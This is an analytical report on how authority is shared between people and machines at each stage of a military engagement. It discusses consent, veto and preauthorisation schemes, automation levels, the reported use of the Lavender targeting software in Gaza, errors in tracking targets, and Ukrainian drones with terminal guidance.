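# Human and machine decision authority across the stages of a military engagement

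## What are the stages of an engagement, and what is being allocated?

A military engagement is an attack on a particular target, together with the work that leads up to the attack and follows it. People or machines have to notice a possible target, identify it, track it, decide whether to attack, carry out the attack and assess the result. This whole sequence is called the engagement cycle.

Machines have done part of this work since the Second World War, though even early systems divided it with people in different ways. The Mk-24 "Fido" torpedo entered combat in May 1943. Once a person had chosen to drop it, it listened for German submarines with hydrophones and steered itself towards them. From the late 1950s SAGE, the network that directed the air defence of the United States, tracked aircraft by itself and showed operators which defences could intercept them, but the operators decided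 whether to order an attack. Both examples come from *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS.

### The targeting sequence

US forces break an engagement into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. They shorten this to F2T2EA or call it the "kill chain". The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018), the most senior officers of the US armed services, describe each step in their manual on targeting.

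The find step begins with a detection that looks worth examining further. Staff may pursue the object, pass it to the planners of later operations, keep looking, discard it or put it on the no-strike list. In the fix step, they concentrate sensors on the object to confirm what it is and locate it precisely enough to strike, and they estimate how long it will stay vulnerable. In the track step, sensors follow the object. A track is the record that links successive detections to one moving object. If the track breaks, staff will probably have to repeat the fix step and perhaps the find step.

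The step called "target" is a decision. Staff check the object against the commander's criteria, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that limit when a force may fire). They estimate the harm to bystanders, choose a weapon and obtain approval. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, notes that this can be the longest of the six steps because it must satisfy so many requirements. In the engage step, the unit with the weapon receives the order and attacks, while identification continues in case something changes. The assess step produces a first battle damage assessment, an estimate of what the attack did to its target.

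These six steps correspond roughly to four broader stages: surveillance (find and fix), tracking (track), attack (engage) and review (assess). The remaining step, target, falls between tracking and attack. It is easy to leave out of a diagram because it involves no new sensor and no weapon. But somebody decides at this step whether the attack will happen, so it belongs with the attack in an analysis of who has authority.

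The boundaries between stages are unclear in other places too. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define the track step as continuing until someone has determined the effect of the attack, so it overlaps with every later step. An armed drone can find and fix a target almost at once, without help from other sensors, and can then attack after a much shorter approval process. Assessment can also start a new cycle. The first damage report does not normally support a recommendation to strike again, but a commander may authorise a second attack after a confirmed miss. Allies also do not all use the same steps. NATO (2016) includes an Italian reservation to its targeting doctrine that inserts "exploit" before "assess".

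The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that finding, fixing, tracking and assessing mostly use sensors and intelligence work, whereas targeting and engaging mostly use forces and decision-making. This is some reason to doubt that the same division of labour between humans and machines will suit all six steps.

### Planned targets and targets of opportunity

The time available for these steps depends heavily on whether anyone expected the target. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners know about early enough to schedule action against them, normally 72 to 96 hours ahead in US air operations. Dynamic targeting covers objects that appear, or become important, during the current day's operations, and a crew may have to complete it in minutes. An earlier revision of the US manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60*, replaced the terms "planned" and "immediate" with "deliberate"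 and "dynamic".

Planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets, and the U.S. Air Force calls it a mistake to equate deliberate targeting with buildings and dynamic targeting with vehicles. Planners can also prepare an attack without fixing its time, for example on a building that becomes a target only when a certain person or piece of equipment arrives. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call targets of this kind on-call targets. Although planners prepare these attacks, crews normally carry them out through the dynamic process.

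Both kinds of target pass through the same six steps. For a planned target, the steps mostly confirm decisions that people made earlier, although they can also lead to a change or cancellation. For an unexpected target, those decisions have yet to be made. The U.S. Air Force lists the drawbacks of acting quickly as less thought about fuse settings and the direction of approach, the use of nearby munitions that may not suit the job, and less protection for the crew. A person's "approval" can therefore mean a decision based on several days of analysis or one based on whatever sensors and software have produced in the last few minutes.

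Who holds the authority to engage also differs between planned and unexpected targets. Once the joint commander has approved a planned mission, the air commander passes that authority to the crews who fly it. For an unexpected target, a crew may first need clearance from a controller elsewhere. The air commander can delegate the authority to a subordinate, or pass it to the crew with criteria they must meet before releasing a weapon. For some politically sensitive targets, the authority stays above the joint commander. Armed forces already move authority up and down the chain of command according to the kind of target and the time left. Giving some of it to a machine extends this practice, with the large difference that nobody can hold the machine to account.

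### Authority, capability and responsibility

Decision authority is the standing permission to make a decision and have it acted on. A system may be able to make a decision without having that permission. For example, Altius drones, made by the American arms company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and coordinate in groups. According to Just Security's 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must still make the final call to engage or abort.

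Outsiders who know what a weapon can do often cannot tell what it was permitted to do. A 2021 United Nations report described the use of a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, against retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had chosen its own targets, but the manufacturer disputes this.

Responsibility is a third matter, and it does not pass to a machine when authority does. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) keeps personnel responsible for how they develop and use AI, however much of the work the software performs. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, go further and hold that machines never make decisions in a morally or legally relevant sense and only execute processes. On that view, "the machine decides" is shorthand for people agreeing to act on the output of a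 process without checking it first. The shorthand is harmless as long as it does not imply that the machine is also to blame for the result.

The most contested term in the field is "autonomous weapon system", which means a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Lundgren and Wood call this the standard view and find it in the American directive, at the International Committee of the Red Cross and in much of the scholarly literature. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 directive refers to intervention by "an operator", where the 2012 version had "a human operator". But the new text defines an operator as a person, so the change seems to make no difference.

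A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. According to CNAS, a person chooses the target before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, while an autonomous weapon selects its target after a person activates it. This distinction can be unclear in practice. Just Security describes a swarm of drones sent against a particular formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search for them one by one, it is unclear whether a person still selected those targets.

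The definition also depends on the word "can", which describes capability. Just Security includes authorisation in the test, so the Altius counts as semi-autonomous in practice because an operator has the final say. The Department of Defense has a stricter approval process. A system with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes must go through the senior review for autonomous weapons, even if operators sometimes choose the semi-autonomous mode, unless its intended use falls under one of the listed exceptions.

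Lundgren and Wood object mainly that the standard view is too broad, since it includes missile interceptors, radar-homing missiles and even landmines. They report that a United Nations expert group has agreed on a similar definition for *lethal* autonomous weapons, with loss of life added as a condition, and they think that definition is too broad as well. For the division of labour across a cycle, though, the standard definition is too narrow in one respect, because it covers only selection and attack. Software that finds most of the candidate targets, or judges whether the target is destroyed, can greatly influence an engagement without making anything an autonomous weapon. Such software is usually a decision-support system, which analyses data or proposes targets and leaves the formal decision to a person.

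### Consent, veto and preauthorisation

A person can share a decision with a machine in three main ways. Under consent, the machine acts only if a person approves. Under a veto, the machine acts unless a person stops it in time. Under preauthorisation, a person approves in advance a class of attacks, defined by limits on target type, place and time, and the machine may then carry out any attack in that class.

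The usual terms for the human's role refer to a loop. With a human "in the loop", the system performs a task, then waits for the person's consent before continuing. With a human "on the loop", the system senses, selects and acts while a person supervises and can veto an action by aborting it. "Out of the loop" means that nobody can intervene once the system is running. Preauthorisation is often associated with "out of the loop", but the two are separate ideas. A commander can approve a class of attacks in advance and still keep a veto over each one, and a weapon can run out of the loop under limits so loose that the approval hardly means anything.

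Consent and veto differ most when the operator does not respond, perhaps because they are busy, confused or cut off by jamming. A system that needs consent will then not attack, but one subject only to a veto will. The protection a veto gives therefore depends on the review window, which is the time between the machine's proposal and the last moment a person can change the outcome. This window may be ten minutes in one system and four seconds in another, even though both have a human on the loop.

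Preauthorisation dates back at least to 1979, when the US Navy fielded CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that listened for submarines and released a homing torpedo when it detected a hostile one. CNAS considers the risk of a wrong attack extremely low because the mine ignored surface ships, the deep sea held no civilian objects, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. LOCAAS, a small air-launched weapon developed in the years after the 1991 Gulf War, could fly out 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles for missile launchers and destroy anything that matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders feared unintended attacks, especially as the search area or duration grew. A data link would have let operators supervise the weapon, but it would have added cost and created a weakness for an enemy to exploit. In both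 cases a person approved a type of target, a place and a period, but the two weapons differed in how well those limits excluded things they should not hit.

American policy requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. CNAS points out that, contrary to a common misreading, the policy does not require a human in or on the loop throughout an engagement. It does require a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area to either stop or obtain further input from an operator, which in effect puts a time limit on preauthorisation.

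### Levels of automation

In 1978, long before the debate about weapons, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a finer division. Their study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles set out a scale of ten levels for how a person and a computer share a decision. In the wording later writers commonly use, the computer offers no help at level 1. At level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

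Level 5 corresponds to consent and level 6 to veto. Moving from one to the other reverses the effect of the operator's silence, from blocking the action to allowing it, so the levels should not be treated as evenly spaced. Levels 7 to 9 also distinguish how the computer reports its actions, which the loop labels do not. At all three it acts without asking, but at level 7 it automatically tells the person afterwards, at level 8 only on request, and at level 9 only when it decides to. This difference matters in practice when a weapon's operator may have to decide on a second strike.

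A scale of this kind describes one decision at a time, but most systems involve many. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each function has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. A single number for the whole system would not show, for example, that it gathers and analyses data automatically, leaves the choice to a person and then executes that choice automatically.

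These four functions are stages of information processing, not stages of an engagement, and all four can occur within a single stage of an engagement. In tracking, for example, a camera collects images of a moving vehicle (acquisition), and software works out whether it is the same vehicle as in the previous image (analysis). A person or software then chooses between following it, calling in another sensor and giving up (decision), and the camera turns or the drone changes course (action). Review also involves all four functions: collecting new images of the wreck, estimating the damage, deciding whether it is sufficient, and either closing the case or asking for another strike. With four stages and four functions in each, a designer has to set a level in sixteen places.

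The model includes criteria for setting the level of automation. The primary criterion is how a given level affects the people involved, since automation changes their work as well as replacing part of it. A follow-up paper, *Designing automation for human use* (2010), lists four effects to examine: mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and the loss of skills. The secondary criteria are the reliability of the automation and the risks of its decisions. The consequences of a wrong decision seem to deserve first place for an attack that nobody can call back, though the model's order may suit automation in general.

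Lundgren and Wood reach a similar position by considering how to define autonomous weapons. They want any description of such a weapon to state which of the six targeting steps it performs by itself, because the same degree of autonomy raises different concerns at different steps. A machine that tracks a target a person has already identified worries them much less than a machine that finds the target and leaves the tracking to a person.

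### Three ways to assign authority

A single-level scheme gives a whole system one autonomy level for the whole mission. In a fixed stage profile, people set different levels for different stages before the mission, and those levels then stay the same. Adaptive allocation lets the levels change during the mission as workload, evidence, time or risk changes.

Suppose an armed drone is searching an area ten kilometres by ten kilometres for a mobile air-defence vehicle, a truck that carries a radar and missiles. The drone has an hour of fuel and a radio link to one operator. The table shows one plausible version of each scheme.

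| Stage | Single-level scheme (veto throughout) | Fixed stage profile | Adaptive allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | The drone picks out the vehicle and treats it as identified unless the operator objects | The drone searches and flags candidates; the operator confirms the identification | As in the fixed profile, but if candidates pile up the drone ranks them and drops the weakest |
| Tracking | The drone follows the vehicle unless the operator redirects it | The drone follows the vehicle by itself | The drone follows by itself until the track breaks; the operator must then identify the vehicle again |
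| Attack | The drone attacks unless the operator stops it in time | The drone attacks only if the operator approves | Consent at first; a veto if the radar locks onto a friendly aircraft; consent again if unknown vehicles come close |
| Review | The drone judges the damage and strikes again unless the operator stops it | The drone films the result; the operator judges it and must approve any second strike | As in the fixed profile, but if the link fails the drone stores its images and may not strike again |

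A designer could also set the single level at consent. The operator would then have to approve every change of course and every closer look, and would probably have little attention left for the most important decision, whether to approve the attack. Using one level for every stage tends to give the machine too much authority over the attack or too little over the search.

Adaptive allocation, unlike the other two, raises the question of who may change the levels. People may keep that power. Patriot and Aegis, the air-defence systems of the US Army and Navy, have an automatic mode for large raids and can return quickly to human control, which CNAS considers especially important when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace. Lundgren and Wood mention armed drones on a reconnaissance mission whose human overseers switch them to reconnaissance and strike once the enemy has been found.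 Some changes in the table, however, follow automatically from a rule, such as the one about the radar lock. In those cases, the people who wrote the rule authorised the change in advance, and a sensor reading triggers it.

Suppose the vehicle passes behind a warehouse for 40 seconds, and a similar truck comes out on the far side. Under the single-level scheme, the drone links the two sightings and proceeds, and the operator has to spot a possible mix-up before the review window closes. Under the fixed profile, the operator must still approve the attack, but the drone handles tracking, so the approval request may carry an identification that the operator gave for a different truck. Under the adaptive scheme, the operator must first identify the truck again, much as US doctrine has staff repeat the fix step after they lose a track. This works only if the drone detects that the track broke.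 If its software links the sightings with high confidence, the operator isn't asked to identify the truck again and is in the same position as under the fixed profile.

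## How much may machines decide while finding and tracking targets?

Finding and tracking targets are the parts of an engagement that people can most easily leave to machines, because sensors produce far more data than anyone can look at and a mistake at this point has not yet hurt anybody. An analyst can still remove a false candidate from the list, and a crew can still identify a lost vehicle again. Nobody seriously disputes the volume of data, but it is much less certain that mistakes will be corrected, because someone later in the cycle has to be able to notice them.

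### The case for wide authority

A drone might search an area of ten kilometres by ten for an air-defence vehicle. If each pixel covers ten centimetres of ground, one pass yields about ten billion pixels, or roughly 4,800 full screens on a high-definition monitor. An operator who spent five seconds on each screen would need almost seven hours, but the drone has fuel for only one hour. Software that discards images of empty fields therefore does a job that the operator could not have done in the time available.

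Searching for people involves more kinds of data. In *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (2024), the Israeli military (IDF) writes that it must work through data from satellite images, intercepted communications, human sources, captured documents and public material to find tens of thousands of militants who hide among civilians. Software can greatly increase the number of targets this work produces. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that it used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza but, with a machine's help, produced 100 in a single day during the fighting of May 2021. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) notes that these figures count targets produced and don't show that strikes or approvals rose by the same factor.

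False alarms in a search also do little harm, provided that people treat a flagged object only as something to look at. If the drone flags 40 vehicles and one of them is the air-defence truck, the operator loses a few minutes checking the other 39. If it misses the truck, the search fails and nobody knows why. A designer should therefore set a search tool to flag too many objects rather than too few, even if most of the flags are wrong. The same setting would be indefensible for a list of things to attack, so using one list for both purposes causes problems.

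Machines may also be steadier than people. +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation of Israeli targeting software that drew on interviews with six intelligence officers, quotes a senior officer, "B.", as saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

Volume is a strong reason to automate the search for targets, but a much weaker reason to automate what comes after it. A force has to cope with however much sensor data there is, but it mostly chooses how many attacks to approve in a day. Supporters of the argument from volume sometimes overlook this difference. According to +972 Magazine, the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit, wrote in a 2021 book that people were a bottleneck both in locating targets and in approving them.

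### Which step amounts to choosing whom to attack?

Lundgren and Wood note that a system in the find phase might gather intelligence, assess it, flag objects or people as hostile, or do some combination of these. In this report, these tasks are called collecting, classifying and nominating.

Collecting data means deciding where to point sensors and which records to keep. This rarely amounts to choosing a target, but it affects who can be targeted and where. Officers told +972 Magazine that Israeli surveillance could easily link people in Gaza to their family houses, and that this was one reason the army attacked suspects at home rather than during military activity. By their account, the ease of making that link influenced where the army attacked, and therefore who else was present.

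Classifying means assigning an object or person to a category, or giving them a score. A score doesn't select anyone until somebody decides what the category includes and how high a score must be to have consequences. The machine then determines which individuals score above that threshold. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their study of Lavender, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) place the software early in the kill chain, well before any weapon. Yet they describe everyone above its threshold as becoming a target for strikes.

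This resembles preauthorisation, since people approve a class in advance and a machine picks its members. But the limits are harder to understand. A commander who laid CAPTOR mines could say they would attack submarines in that stretch of deep water, but one who approves "everyone who scores above 80" can't say in ordinary words who that is.

Nominating means putting a particular object or person forward for attack. The IDF insists that a suggestion is not a decision, which is formally correct. Whether a nomination amounts to a choice in practice depends on what happens if nobody considers it further. If the name stays on a list until an analyst builds a case from other evidence, the machine has only directed the analyst's attention. But if the attack goes ahead unless somebody finds a reason against it, the formal requirement for human consent works as a veto. When nobody has the time or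 material to find such a reason, people can seldom use that veto, and the machine has in effect chosen the target.

A later approval step may catch most of a machine's errors or almost none, depending partly on what evidence the reviewer has. Suppose a system makes 1,000 nominations and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer who has separate evidence and catches four in five of the errors will let 20 wrong nominations through. A reviewer who sees only the material that caused the errors may let through nearly all 100. An organisation chart would show the same approval step in both cases. Experiments on automation bias measure how readily people under pressure accept machine output, but even a fully attentive reviewer can't detect an error that doesn't show in the available evidence.

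Reviewers look at what the search software flagged, so they can discover false alarms, at least in principle, but they never see a launcher it missed. To learn what the system misses, a force would also have to inspect a random sample of the material it discarded.

### What is documented about Lavender

Lavender is the best-documented case of software that suggests people as possible targets, although most of what outsiders know about it comes from anonymous witnesses. Officers who had served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 told +972 Magazine that Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, searched for them among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. A related system, Habsora or "the Gospel", marks buildings.

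Rehak, a computer scientist, describes the method as positive-unlabelled learning. Developers using this technique train a model on confirmed examples of one category and many unlabelled cases, without confirmed examples of the opposite category. It suits an army that has files on some militants but no certified list of civilians. It also makes false alarms hard to measure, because nobody has labelled the people who should score low.

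The characteristics are ambiguous. The Unit 8200 commander's book does not name Lavender, but its examples for such a machine include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* notes that displaced people do these things to survive. If the model learned what was unusual in peacetime, many ordinary people would look unusual in wartime. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the Israeli military used in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

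According to the officers, Lavender at its peak marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior. The army first used it as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then gave general approval for its use. After that, the officers said, they had to treat its output almost as an order. They did not have to ask why it had selected a person or look at the raw intelligence.

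One identity check remained. B. said he checked dozens of targets a day, spending about 20 seconds on each, mainly to make sure the person was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. He could usually tell from the voice. He said he had "zero added value as a human". If the target was male, permission to bomb followed, subject to an assessment of the expected harm to bystanders.

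An impossible workload doesn't quite explain the twenty-second checks, since even 90 of them take only half an hour. B. may have had plenty of other work, and the whole system had tens of thousands of names to process. Still, another officer gave a different reason, saying that a junior militant wasn't worth the manpower and time. By that account, people decided how much certainty a strike required.

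The check's length also matters less than what it could detect. B. said the most common mistake arose when a Hamas member gave his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. Listening for a male voice would catch a phone that had passed to a wife or daughter, but not one that had passed to another man, however carefully the officer listened.

### How to read the 10% error rate

By the reported figure, about one in ten of the people Lavender selected did not belong to the category. For 37,000 people, that would be about 3,700 wrong identifications. This number is an extrapolation, and it is not a count of deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list.

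A classifier with this error rate can still look extremely accurate by another measure. To produce 3,700 false alarms, Lavender would have had to misclassify only about one in 600 of Gaza's other residents. When a system scores an entire population to find a small group, misclassifying even a tiny share of everyone else produces many wrong names.

The main weakness of the sample is that it tested one version of the list, and the list changed. Its size is a smaller problem, since a random sample of 300 would put the true rate within about three or four percentage points of the result. B. said that officers attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, and that broader definitions of "Hamas operative" brought in police and civil defence staff. Suppose that 20,000 people score above a strict threshold and 90% of them are militants. If a lower threshold adds 17,000 people, of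 whom 60% are militants, the share of people wrongly listed rises from 10% to 24% without any change to the software.

It was also unclear who counted as a militant. One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. As the officers described it, the sample was checked for affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than membership of its armed wing. The error rate was therefore probably higher than 10% for at least some of the lists that officers used. Nobody outside the army has audited the 10% figure, and it would be more useful alongside an error rate for human analysts who had done the same work with the time they used to have.

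### The army's reply

The IDF calls the claim that these tools select targets autonomously completely false. According to its account, last updated in October 2026, Lavender is a database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence, and a person's presence in it can't be the sole basis for an attack. The IDF says a trained analyst must examine the intelligence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. It says each strike requires its own assessment of expected civilian harm. In a separate reply to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

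The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. +972 Magazine obtained footage in which he describes a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, which is a prediction about individuals. His staff then rank the results and set a threshold. The system may not have been Lavender, and he stressed that people make the decisions.

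In the dispute over human review, by contrast, both accounts could be largely true. The army describes what its procedures require, and the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of a war. A written procedure is weak evidence that hurried staff followed it, and six anonymous witnesses can't establish how common a practice was. Records of how long analysts spent on each name, and how many names they rejected, would settle much of the dispute. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a London defence think tank, says outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems, but concludes that the evidence points to a use of AI that put speed before accuracy. The Jerusalem Post, summarising a Washington Post investigation, reports that senior army officers debated whether the recommendations received enough scrutiny.

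The argument resumed in September 2026 with *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), a documentary of testimony from Israeli personnel. According to JNS's *IDF rejects ‘NAZA’ claims of deliberate targeting of Gaza civilians*, the army objected that the film's intelligence witnesses mostly knew only the "limited, initial stages" of the process. It said they had not seen the work of planners, legal advisers, specialists in reducing civilian harm and the commanders who approve or reject strikes.

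This is a fair objection to any claim that the witnesses saw the whole process, but it is less reassuring about mistaken identity. Planners choose a weapon and estimate who else is in the building, and a lawyer considers whether the expected gain justifies the expected harm. Both can do this conscientiously for the wrong man if they take his identity from the file. The army says these procedures have led to demands for more intelligence, so later staff do sometimes send a case back. To judge the risk of mistaken identity, it would help to know how often they did so because they doubted who the target was.

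Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, reaches the harsher conclusion that AI gave mass bombardment the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions. This claim concerns intent as well as procedure, and the record of how Lavender worked cannot prove it. The more limited criticism does not depend on intent. Several approvals in a row offer little protection against an early error if they all rely on the same identification.

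### How a track keeps or loses its identity

A typical tracker predicts where an object should be at the next look, searches the region around that point and links the best match to the existing track. It may compare speed, shape and colour as well as position. A person or a program has already labelled the object, for example as an "air-defence vehicle", and the tracker applies that label to each new detection.

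A tracker's confidence is its estimate of how likely it is that successive detections show the same object. If it is 98% sure that two detections show the same truck, that figure is not evidence that the truck carries missiles. Small chances of error also add up over a track. If a track passes through 50 ambiguous moments, with a 99% chance of a correct link at each, and the errors are independent, the chance that every link is correct is only about 60%.

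The risk of following the wrong vehicle grows quickly with the length of a gap in tracking. A truck that moves at ten metres per second and disappears for 40 seconds can be anywhere within 400 metres of where it was last seen, an area of about half a square kilometre. After five minutes the radius is three kilometres and the area about 28 square kilometres. If the district has two similar trucks per square kilometre, the number of possible matches rises from about one to more than 50. Roads narrow the search in practice, but the number of matches still grows with time.

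A tracker can switch to the wrong object when two vehicles cross or when one emerges from cover in place of the other. Even if it follows the right object, the original identification can become outdated. A truck may have unloaded its missiles and taken on refugees, or a soldier may have been wounded or surrendered. The tracker's measurements may not show that anything has changed.

Tracking people by phone combines both problems, because the sensor follows a device rather than the person who was labelled. Officers told +972 Magazine that people in Gaza constantly changed phones during the war, and that no automatic method could reliably match numbers to people. The army still used several programs, including "Where's Daddy?", to follow thousands of people at once and alert a targeting officer when one appeared to have come home. The officer then marked the house for bombing. The magazine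 reports that on several occasions the person was not inside when the bomb fell, because nobody had verified his location in real time.

One source said that relatively low-ranking officers could add names to such a tracker, and that he had added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. Where an alert normally leads to a strike, deciding to track someone is close to deciding to attack them, so the authority to do it should be held at a correspondingly high level.

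The army also used phone counts to estimate how many civilians remained in an area. *How Israeli military’s AI is marking Gaza children, civilians for death*, the Turkish broadcaster TRT World's account of the Washington Post's reporting, describes software that counted active phones around 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The bombing could proceed if the count indicated that less than a quarter of the population was still there. Soldiers said the method did not account for phones that were switched off, children who had no phones or places with poor signal.

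### When a person should confirm the identity again

American doctrine already has staff repeat the fix step when they lose a track. That rule is sound but incomplete, because a target's identification can become wrong without any visible break in the track. The events below seem serious enough to require a person to look again before anyone relies on the track for an attack.

| Event | What may have changed | What the person needs to establish |
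|---|---|---|
| Sensors lose the object for longer than a set limit | The track may have resumed on a similar object nearby | Whether a new image shows features of the original object |
| A similar object passes very close | The two tracks may have swapped labels | Which object is which, from images before and after |
| Another sensor or crew takes over | The new sensor may have picked up a neighbouring object | Whether both sensors show the same thing at the same place |
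| A phone changes number, user or pattern of use | Somebody else may be carrying it | Who has it, from a source other than the phone |
| A tracked person enters a building or a crowd | The signal may not match the person's actual position | Whether the person is there, and who else is |
| A set time passes since the last human identification | The person or vehicle may no longer be a lawful target | Whether the original grounds still hold |
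| Staff change the threshold or definition behind the nomination | The evidence may no longer meet the standard that reviewers assume | Whether this case would pass under the old rule |

The limits in such rules should depend on the surroundings. Losing sight of a vehicle for forty seconds matters little if it is the only one on a desert road, but it matters a great deal in city traffic. If every passing van triggered a request to reconfirm the target, the operator would soon approve them all by habit. In a better design, the software would keep following the object after a doubtful event but remove its confirmed label. The track would still be useful for surveillance, and a person would have to restore the label only if somebody wanted to attack.

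Reconfirmation also needs evidence that does not come from the source in doubt. TRT World describes a further check in Gaza in which soldiers obtained live photographs of people in their homes and used facial recognition to compare them with data on suspected Hamas members in the Lavender database. If the software worked well, this check would reveal that a suspect's phone had passed to his brother, which the voice check could not. But if Lavender had wrongly classified a man, his photograph would still match his file, and the match would make the mistaken nomination look better supported.

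### Human identification followed by machine tracking

Lundgren and Wood worry much less about machines tracking targets than about machines finding them, as long as a person identified the target from their own awareness of the situation.

The comparison seems right in most cases, because identifying an object and tracking it are different tasks. Once a person has identified a truck, the machine only has to determine whether it is still following the same truck, which someone can check against earlier images. But when the machine selects the candidate, a person may follow it attentively for an hour without learning whether it should have been a candidate at all. That attention goes into keeping track of the object, yet it can easily create the impression that somebody has verified the target.

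Lundgren and Wood's condition that people rely on their own awareness of the situation is essential. An officer who adopts a name from Lavender after listening to a voice has formally identified a target, but in substance the machine made the identification. If the officer then hands the target's phone to an automatic tracker, the process is closer to a machine both finding and tracking the target.

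The ranking can also reverse in unusual cases. A machine that follows a human-identified suspect's phone through a crowded city for a week raises much more concern than one that finds a warship on the open sea and asks a person to watch it. The kind of target and the length of the track therefore matter as well as the order of the tasks. Lundgren and Wood themselves note that machines generally identify military platforms more reliably than they judge whether a person is a combatant. Wide machine authority is therefore easier to defend in a search for radar trucks than for members of an armed group.

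On some small attack drones used in Ukraine, a person identifies the target and a computer then tracks it. A pilot normally flies such a drone through a live video link, which often fails near the target. Jamming may block the signal, or the drone may descend behind trees or buildings. On drones with terminal guidance, the pilot marks an object on the screen while the picture is still good. An onboard computer then finds the same object in each new image and steers towards it, even if the link fails.

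The machine has little discretion here. Unlike models that choose the object themselves, these drones attack a particular object that the operator has already approved, and the software decides only which part of the next image shows it. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers its last 500 metres in 18 seconds, so the identification has far less time to become outdated than when someone tracks a phone for days.

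Once the radio link to a drone fails, the operator can no longer reconfirm the target or call off the strike, even if the drone is still ten seconds away and a child has walked into view. If smoke hides the target vehicle or a similar one pulls up beside it, the drone may lock onto the wrong object. A designer can reduce this risk by making the drone break off when the match becomes poor. However, some drones that would have hit the right vehicle will then break off too, and the safeguard doesn't help if the software matches the wrong vehicle with high confidence.

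Militaries are interested in the technology mainly because it raises hit rates. Kateryna Bondar (2025), of the Washington think tank CSIS, estimated in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that autonomous navigation raised drones' success rate from 10–20% to around 70–80%. If each attempt is independent, one hit would take an average of five to ten drones at the lower rate and fewer than two at the higher.

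That comparison probably overstates the software's benefit. In October 2024 Reuters reported an estimate from Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, that most units hit with 30–50% of their piloted drones, while new pilots might manage only 10%. Compared with an experienced crew, the software would come closer to doubling the hit rate than to raising it fivefold, and novices would benefit most. Bondar's figure is also an estimate rather than the result of a controlled trial, and autonomous navigation covers more than the final lock on a target. Jamming, tactics and pilots' skill all change quickly, so a rate from early 2025 is a poor guide to late 2026.

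Hit rates also don't show how often a drone strikes something other than what its pilot marked, which is the error that matters most for the division of authority. If the lock jumps to a different vehicle, a unit that records only explosions on vehicles may count the strike as a success. A strike on the marked vehicle also counts as a success, even if the pilot marked an ambulance by mistake. To judge the tracking software, one would need to count strikes on the marked object separately from strikes on anything else.

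## Who should authorise an attack, and who should be able to stop it?

Staff can redo a bad search or repair a broken track, but nobody can undo an attack. The decision to attack therefore needs better grounds than earlier decisions, and it matters whether somebody can still call the attack off once it has begun. Consent, veto and preauthorisation all make an attack depend on a person's authority, but they differ in what that person knows when using it and in how much can change before the weapon hits.

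### What the person knows, and what can change

Suppose the armed drone from the earlier example has found its air-defence truck, and its missile will take 40 seconds to arrive.

Under consent, the operator decides about one truck in one place, with a recent picture of the truck and its surroundings. They do not know what will happen during the missile's 40-second flight. If a bus pulled up beside the truck in that time, the operator would have consented to an attack they never considered. A good consent scheme therefore often includes a veto as well, which the operator can use by diverting the missile at any point in its flight.

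The risk is much smaller for some targets. Outlook India (2026) describes a new Ukrainian interceptor for use against attack drones. The operator selects an incoming drone and gives the command to engage, and the interceptor then guides itself. An attack drone in flight is unlikely to become a civilian object before the interceptor reaches it.

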